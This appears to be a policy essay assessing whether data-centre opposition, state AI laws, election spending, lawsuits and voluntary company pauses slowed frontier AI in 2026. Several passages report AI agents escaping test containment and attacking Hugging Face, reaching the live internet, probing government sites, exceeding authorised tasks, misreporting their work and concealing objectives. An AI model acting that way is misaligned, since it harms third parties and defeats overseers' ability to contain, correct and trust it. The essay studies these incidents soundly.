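The biggest gap in the evidence is that the trackers' totals don't show how many developers built the same capacity elsewhere. Developers have strong reasons to try to do so. Having some computers near a chatbot's users helps it answer quickly, but training doesn't require quick replies, so a firm can train a model wherever it finds enough power.

Places friendlier to data centres are getting harder to find in the United States. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups across 49 states, all but Hawaii, up from 396 groups at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named five more states that could follow New York and Texas. But opposition within a state may not reach every county, and a developer needs only one willing county with a good power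 line.

Local governments can also reject a data centre and still fail to stop it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but the developer sued, the township settled, and construction began weeks after the vote.

Firms can also build data centres abroad. Opposition is spreading in Europe, Australia and South Africa, according to TechSpot, but the Gulf monarchies have plenty of energy and money, and their residents have few ways to object. Exporting the best AI chips there requires an American licence, so the US government, unlike a county board, could limit such moves.

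Moving to another site still takes time. In some areas a new grid connection takes five to seven years, so a developer that loses a site with a connection already arranged may have to wait years for another. Large firms protect themselves by pursuing several sites at once, while a smaller developer with one site and a loan to repay has more to lose.

### Generators on site

A firm that builds its own power station can avoid waiting for a grid connection. S&P Global quotes John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra Energy, predicting that "more and more of the market is going to go there", especially where connections are slow.

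Burning its own gas lets a firm bypass the grid operator, but the turbines need air-pollution permits, and neighbours who dislike a data centre may object more to one with its own power station. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that Abbott's first order, which covered only grid connections, left about 300 large data centres facing delays, while many others escaped. His second order, on environmental permits, could also reach sites that planned to burn their own gas.

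### Can developers buy off their opponents?

Residents mostly object to noise, traffic, water use and higher electricity bills. One resident, quoted by Fortune from local media, asked, "When they make infrastructure improvements, who does that cost go to?" and answered that it goes to the utility's customers. Developers can resolve that complaint by paying for the improvements themselves. Texas Governor Greg Abbott demanded that data centres "pay their own way", and within a week of his August order several operators, including Skybox and Mara, had committed to his standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). New York's policy would also require developers to contribute to grid upgrades.

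In Luders's terms, the concession cost is low, because a small share of a data centre's budget can pay for large local benefits. Applied Digital's site in Harwood costs about $3 billion, and one percent of that is $30 million, or about $32,000 for every resident of the town. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI and other companies have begun to promise communities more benefits since the election.

Money doesn't always overcome local opposition. The developers of Project Jarvis offered to supply their own water and to set the buildings back far enough that drivers wouldn't see them, but they still lost. One of the leaders of Harwood's campaign worried about noise at an elementary school about a mile away, which a payment wouldn't reduce. Some people simply want the land to remain farmland.

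But enough residents will probably settle to keep local opposition from becoming a general halt. People who fear superintelligence can still work with residents against a particular site, as long as they don't assume the residents share that fear.

### Protest or shortages?

Data centres would be running late even without protesters. Sightline expected 30–50% of the projects due in 2026 to miss their dates, and blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as community opposition. These delays overlap, so adding them together overstates their effect. Suppose a site needs a transformer that takes 30 months to arrive and a zoning approval that normally takes 24. If opponents extend the approval by a year, to 36 months, they delay the project by only six months, because it would have had to wait 30 months for the transformer anyway.

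Official refusals are the clearest evidence of an effect. Of Relae's 16 cancellations, local governments formally denied seven and zoning bans stopped four. The developers of the other five withdrew, but they may also have lacked power, money or customers. Project Jarvis is hard to classify because it lost a local vote but continued until the governor proposed a new law.

The effect of cancelling data centres also depends on whether chips or buildings are scarcer. If chipmakers can produce only enough for 12 gigawatts a year and developers have 15 gigawatts of sites ready, opponents can cancel 3 gigawatts without reducing the world's computing, because the chips go into the remaining buildings. Any further cancellations would leave chips unused. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips but not enough powered buildings to plug them into. If such shortages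 are still common, opponents are now restricting one of the industry's scarcest inputs, and the estimate by UBS analysts that pauses endanger about 30% of American capacity due in 2028 is at least plausible.

Most of the effect of local opposition will be delayed, because opponents mostly win before construction starts and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The models that firms train in 2027 will run largely in buildings that already have permits.

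## Can movements win binding laws against the industry's money?

A county board can refuse to let a firm build a data centre, but only a state or national government can set conditions on the models the firm trains. Since 2024, campaigners have won two state laws on frontier AI and helped stop Congress from overriding such laws. Neither law prevents a company from training a more powerful model.

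### Quiet issues and loud ones

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to win on issues the public ignores but can lose when the public is watching. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers and hardly at all to most voters. Politicians mostly followed the managers' advice, because managers understood the subject and voters wouldn't punish politicians for listening to them. When voters pay attention, as they often do to executives' pay, expertise and lobbying have less influence.

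The theory depends on how much people care as well as what they think. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 voters worry about AI, but only 20 of them would switch to the opponent because a candidate opposes regulation, while five other voters would switch to the candidate for the same reason. The candidate loses a net 15 votes to the opponent, which changes the margin by 30 votes, or three percentage points. That matters in a close race, but a candidate in a safe seat can ignore it.

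Polls show wide concern about AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans had fears about the growth of AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But when Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, at most about 1% named AI or other technology. Concern has risen since then, so AI may now rank higher, but polls that ask only about AI can't show whether it does.

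In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen added a warning that platform companies such as Amazon and Uber can draw political power from users who don't want politicians to interfere with a service they like. In 2015, New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of Uber cars. Uber changed its app to show customers the long waits they might face, and the city dropped the plan. The city imposed a limit in 2018, after congestion and the suicides of several taxi drivers had drawn attention to the service's harms.

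ChatGPT has about a billion monthly users, so OpenAI could in principle mount a similar campaign. But the laws that campaigners have proposed for frontier AI mostly wouldn't take a chatbot away from anyone. The industry's election ads also suggest that it doesn't expect users to defend it. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, an industry-backed committee spent about $372,000 on an ad for the Republican Chris Gober. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ad praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but didn't explicitly mention AI, which is closer to quiet politics than to Uber's approach. Gober won the nomination.

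### What survived in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious attempt in an American state to impose binding rules on frontier AI. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a youth-led campaign group. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down, a safety plan and yearly outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

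OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done harm. Both chambers passed the weaker bill by large margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Few voters were following the issue closely enough to punish him for the veto.

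A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's replacement bill. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or outside audits, or forbid the release of a dangerous model. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

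New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provision even later. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the largest fines by 90%, and brought the bill much closer to California's law. New York still kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and it gained a new oversight office.

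| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids releasing a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the model's training computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Replaced by amendments | Takes effect January 2027 |

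At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. Being caught breaking a published promise could cost a company more, especially if it has shareholders who can sue.

Both laws are legally binding, but they are concessions rather than binding conditions on development. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan and can loosen it later if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said the bill would formalise practices that leading developers already followed. The law therefore changed little at Anthropic, but it makes it harder for any large developer to stop publishing its plans when competition gets tougher.

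Industry lobbying partly explains why provisions were dropped between the first bill and the last, but Governors Newsom and Hochul also had their own reasons. Both worried about driving investment away, and many AI companies are based in California. Campaigners persuaded two legislatures to pass a ban on releasing dangerous models, but each time a single official, the governor, kept it from becoming law.

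### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress for *pre-emption*, a federal law that overrides them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Child-safety groups, musicians and state officials from both parties attacked the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

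This result fits Culpepper's theory unusually well, because a measure that might have passed unnoticed became embarrassing once people noticed it. But public attention wasn't the only reason for the reversal. Senators also faced governors and attorneys general who were defending their own powers.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and tying some federal broadband money to those laws. A president can't repeal a state's statute, but can make it expensive to defend. Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026) credits the venture firm with successfully pushing for the order, though Johnston's group, the Midas Project, campaigns against the industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information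 Center has contested every such federal move since. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* says Colorado's AI law has become the main test case.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a compromise draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

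The draft included the outside audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53, and it would have applied nationwide. But it would probably have suspended both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stopped any state from passing something stricter until 2029. A campaigner who expects dangerous systems by 2028 could reasonably refuse three years without state laws, while one who thinks a divided Congress will pass nothing better might accept the draft.

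Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks the Democrats' win could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the most sweeping AI bill to reach Congress so far. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and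 companies could be dissolved, which Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

If enacted as written, this would impose a halt followed by a binding condition. How much it stopped permanently would depend on its definitions. Sanders and Casar define a superintelligent system as one that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A strict regulator might apply that to models companies already sell. Casar also highlighted a ban on "precursor" abilities, which include deceiving humans, and Anthropic has told investors that its models sometimes conceal their objectives. A lenient regulator could apply the same words only to systems far beyond today's.

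Some employees of the frontier firms support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the current path would most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to confront superintelligence, did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

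Trump is the larger obstacle. The week of the announcement, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats won far fewer seats than that. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him, such a law will have to wait until 2029, when Irreplaceable also plans to get its own rules through.

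### The plan Anthropic's chief executive wants

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a narrower law. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the frontier firms, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

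The government's power to block training would be a binding condition, much stronger than anything in SB 53. The waiting period would slow progress more if AI is already improving quickly. Suppose a firm builds a much stronger model every 12 months, and a 75-day wait (about two and a half months) adds its full length to each cycle. Each model then takes 14.5 months, and progress slows by about 17%. If AI has cut the cycle to four months, the same wait stretches it to 6.5 months and slows progress by about 38%. The slowdown would be smaller for a firm that could do other useful research during the wait.

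David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that rules end up serving the companies they are meant to control, often by keeping out competitors. If complying costs $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current annual revenue but 10% of the revenue of a rival that brings in $500 million.

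That is a good reason to exempt smaller companies, but a weak reason to reject the whole plan. A wait before using a much stronger model mainly burdens the companies closest to the frontier, including Anthropic. Whether the law protected incumbents would depend on who had to comply and whether officials could refuse permission in practice. Sacks's allies in the venture industry have a financial interest in looser rules, and Amodei may have one in rules that slow his competitors.

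Amodei already wants these rules, so enacting them would mainly constrain Anthropic's rivals, though a law would also hold Anthropic to the plan if he changed his mind.

### Who paid for the elections?

Venture capitalists have few decisive votes inside the frontier firms, but they supply much of the industry's political money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of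 national rules that overrides state laws.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In February, the company announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. So some of the industry's money has helped campaigners for safety laws, and few earlier movements got such help from their targets. However, a movement that relies on Anthropic's allies may find it harder to oppose Anthropic.

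AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

Bores lost, but the seat went to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, and Nathan Calvin of Encode gave Axios a reason: "I think they know they were not responsible for it" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Public First had outspent its rival by nearly two to one, but it didn't get the result it wanted either.

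John O'Farrell was the first general partner that Andreessen Horowitz hired. In *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O’Farrell, 2026), he argues that the network mainly meant to frighten other politicians, rather than to win seats: "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." He notes that the ads against Bores said little about AI, and that one attacked him over technology for immigration enforcement. O'Farrell also disapproves of Public First's spending, and would rather the industry paid to educate politicians and the public about AI.

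His former partners see the danger differently. Horowitz has argued that outdated rules could delay medical advances and so harm more people than they save, and promised that the firm would use its donations to oppose candidates "who aim to kill America's advanced technological future". If he is right about the medical benefits, defeating a bad law could save lives. But voters can't judge that argument from an ad that never mentions AI.

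Intimidation is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too frightened to write, but it didn't work on everyone. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI money throughout his state Senate campaign and won his race in June.

### Did the backed candidates win?

According to White's *Election results*, AI and cryptocurrency groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. Weighted by dollars spent, the rate was 72%, because the groups had spent more per race where they lost. Both figures combine two industries, and the AI money came from both sides of the argument over regulation, so neither figure measures the AI industry's success alone.

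A committee can also raise its success rate by giving to candidates who would win anyway. Suppose it backs 18 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and two who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 18 or 19 winners, a rate of about 92%, even if its money changes nothing. Most of the $10 million that Leading the Future spent in the general election went to safe seats, and Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races.

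Close races give a better test. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money, and the candidates those groups backed had lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Cryptocurrency groups supplied much of the money spent in those defeats, including $64 million in Ohio. By White's descriptions, AI groups had spent money in nine of the twelve races, counting spending in the primaries. Their side lost six of the nine and won two, and AI groups had backed opposite sides in the other.

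The largest of these efforts backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Counts of how much AI committees spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Those defeats don't prove that voters rejected lighter regulation. It was a very good year for Democrats, and most of the industry-backed candidates who lost close races were Republicans. Public First had also supported one of the losers, in an Alabama primary. One of the two wins, in Colorado, was a victory for the side that wants more regulation, since Public First had spent $600,000 against the losing Republican. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

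The results do fit the weaker half of Culpepper's claim, that business can lose when the public is paying attention. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the public was mostly paying attention to data centres, and a legislator can satisfy those voters without regulating the training of new models. Campaigners who want a pause still have to make training as prominent an issue as electricity bills.

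### Suing under laws that already exist

State attorneys general can act against AI firms without new legislation. Every state has a consumer protection law that forbids companies to mislead the public, and these laws apply to AI firms. In 2024, Texas used its law to get Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals, to agree to describe its products' error rates more accurately. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children. Both cases concerned particular products, and the Texas settlement is a concession by Pieces.

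California went much further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its models. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

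California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but assured the public that it was testing them under strict control, and that it ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation.

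He is relying on two old kinds of law. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. States used existing laws in much the same way against tobacco companies in the 1990s.

The fines could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and its business. If 80 incidents each counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

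Safety campaigners have more to gain from the court orders that Bonta wants. A judge could order OpenAI to stop testing dangerous models without adequate containment, and OpenAI could not waive that order when a competitor got ahead. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act places such a binding condition on development. The order would apply only to OpenAI, though other firms might change their practices to avoid similar lawsuits.

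On at least one point, OpenAI can reasonably argue that it has already fixed the problem. It says it has been building more isolated testing environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The attack itself gave OpenAI strong reasons to make these changes, so Bonta's lawsuit deserves little credit for them so far.

Public nuisance claims also have a mixed record. California counties and cities won $305 million from former makers of lead paint in 2019, in a case that began in 2000. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a similar judgment over opioids in 2021, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a legal product. OpenAI's agents attacked someone else's computers, which looks more like an ordinary nuisance than selling a medicine does. But if this case took 19 years, as the lead paint case did, it would end in 2045.

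## Have campaigns slowed frontier AI so far?

In 2026, two frontier firms slowed down without waiting for laws or lawsuits, which can take years to constrain a company. OpenAI paused training twice and dropped a planned release, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Campaigners had demanded pauses since 2023, but in most of these cases the company was responding to something its own models had done, so campaigners probably deserve only a little of the credit.

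### The six months after the 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab agreed to pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most tests. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Neither model was more powerful than GPT-4, so they didn't break the letter's terms, but both companies were plainly trying to catch up.

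Nothing suggests that the letter changed OpenAI's plans. In April, Altman said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't "for some time", which looked like compliance, but he also complained that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was necessary.

The letter had more effect on politics. It made the idea of a pause familiar, and some observers credited it with making governments treat AI as a more urgent issue. Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November.

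Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for research, but a pause could also have given legislators time to write rules, however weak the models were.

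### What slowed the firms in 2026

| Step | Stated reason | Internal evidence | Public pressure | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | July's attack on Hugging Face, and its next model's hacking ability | Failed containment, early capability results | Employees' letter of 28 July | Amodei called for a slowdown in September |
| Executives call for a slower pace (from 12 September) | AI speeding up AI research, and the same attack | Faster progress since about the summer | Coxon's resignation on 9 September | Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei |
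| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models (about 25 September to 1 October) | A model in training reached the live internet | Failed network restrictions | Lawmakers and experts wanted a slowdown | Anthropic announced a delay two months later |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Poor results on safety tests | Worse than its predecessor on two tests | As above | Some users promised to switch to Anthropic |
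| Anthropic delays training (30 November) | A higher standard of safety | No specific incident | Protests on 19 November, critical statement days earlier | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month |

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

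OpenAI didn't mention any campaign, but that is weak evidence that campaigns had no influence, because companies rarely credit their critics. The changes it made are stronger evidence, because they closely match what had gone wrong in July. It isolated its training systems better, restricted their internet access, and expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI would very probably have made these changes even if nobody had ever protested outside its offices.

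The September halt also followed a failure. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its case for the training's safety had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. When a model reached it on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run. About five days later, it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

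Public pressure may have influenced how widely OpenAI applied its training pause and how openly it announced it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing earlier misbehaviour by its agents, while lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI labs to slow down. The experts included independent evaluators, who need not belong to a campaign to embarrass a company by publishing their findings.

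OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra allows a rough comparison between the effects of public alarm and test results. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it released two more models, Sol and Luna, about a week before shelving GPT-6.1 (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Public alarm was already high when Sol and Luna came out. The known difference was in the test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The models also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the tests mattered more than the public mood.

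Shelving the model did hurt OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the news broke just before OpenAI's developer conference and that users promised to move to Anthropic. Jackson also suspects that OpenAI had noticed investors reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But the delay was short. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after customers had expected GPT-6.1.

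### The delay without an incident

Campaigners have a better claim to some credit for Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

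When a company slows down without a serious incident, it is more likely that something else, such as a campaign, made the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a serious incident a company pauses 90% of the time without a campaign and 95% of the time with one. The campaign then makes the difference in 5 of every 95 pauses that occur during a campaign, or one in 19. Now suppose that when there is no incident, the company slows down 20% of the time without a campaign and 40% of the time with one. The campaign then makes the difference in half of the slowdowns that occur during a campaign.

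Anthropic was under pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the protest at its headquarters on 19 November and a statement issued days earlier by a coalition that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had organised. The statement said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company.

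The researchers' criticism may have hurt Anthropic more than the protest did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals nearly always become more interested in that practice. Similarly, Anthropic could lose one of its main advantages in hiring safety-minded researchers if they stop believing that it is more careful than its competitors.

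But Amodei had called for a slower pace two months before the protest, and the founders have enough votes to accept a delay that shareholders dislike, so they may have done what they already wanted. Without internal records or testimony, outsiders can't tell whether outside pressure changed their decision. Campaigners and critical researchers seem to deserve some credit for the timing and length of the delay, though probably not most of it.

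Shareholders didn't seem to dislike the delay. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, adding about $194 billion to the company's value. This appears to count against the theory that listed companies can't afford to slow down. But Nolan also reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Some investors may have bought shares because of the rumours, so one day's trading can't show that they approved of the delay.

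The delay probably cost Anthropic some money. Leaving all of its research computing idle for six weeks would have wasted about $6.5 billion, based on next year's commitments and the 80% share that research took in early 2026. The actual cost should be much lower, because the company could use those machines for other research.

### Did campaigns make a slowdown possible?

Amodei's September essay marked a large change in what AI executives were willing to say in public. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies joined his call for a slowdown within two days, including Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter.

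Campaigners can argue that they made this possible. An executive who proposes slowing down takes a risk if customers, investors and legislators have never heard of the danger, and by 2026 campaigners had been explaining the danger for more than three years. Amodei also took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July employees' letter, and his essay came three days after Coxon's resignation drew wide attention to the subject. But the essay is nearly 4,000 words long, so he may have started it before Coxon resigned.

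However, the technology had also changed a great deal since 2023. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly controlled agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. A campaign can prepare people to listen to such a warning, but the evidence for this one came from the companies' own work.

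The calls also required very little of the executives. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to only the first of his three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second needed other companies to agree on limits, and the third needed governments to cooperate. An executive who asks for a joint slowdown looks responsible immediately but gives up nothing until the others agree. Musk signed the 2023 letter and still launched xAI.

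Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted at the time that other forces were still pushing companies to accelerate. OpenAI released Sol and Luna the following week. In November, Altman called the race between AI companies "a bad thing" and asked for more caution, NPR reported.

Anthropic later made larger, though still modest, sacrifices. Nolan reports that it will try a 14-day version of the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

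In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this makes up for the harm of Anthropic's broader strategy. Anthropic says it needs to be near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, but its progress also makes them race harder. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

A company can also be delayed and still progress faster than before. In early November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the coming year, the company would make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the old speed (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8).

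Still, executives can damage their credibility by breaking a promise, even one that was easy to make. Amodei said in September that the industry must slow down, so he would have looked insincere if Anthropic had started training its next model on schedule. Campaigns may do better by holding executives to such statements than by dismissing them as publicity.

### Who gains when one firm pauses?

A pause at one company can speed up its rivals, because customers who leave may spend their money with them instead. Jackson expects companies trailing the leaders to have especially strong reasons to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

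The gain could also go to developers of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models take to match the best closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models or more than a few months ahead of each other.

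These estimates depend heavily on the test. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Kimi ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index. In late October, the testing company added harder software, science and reasoning tasks and more unpublished questions. On the new version, the same model ranked twelfth with 47 points, while the best American models scored between 62 and 65. Public rankings also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the real American lead may be longer.

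A short lead limits how long a company or country can slow down before a follower catches up. Suppose the follower keeps moving at the leader's normal speed, while the leader drops to a fraction *s* of that speed. If the lead is *L*, the follower catches up after

*L* / (1 − *s*).

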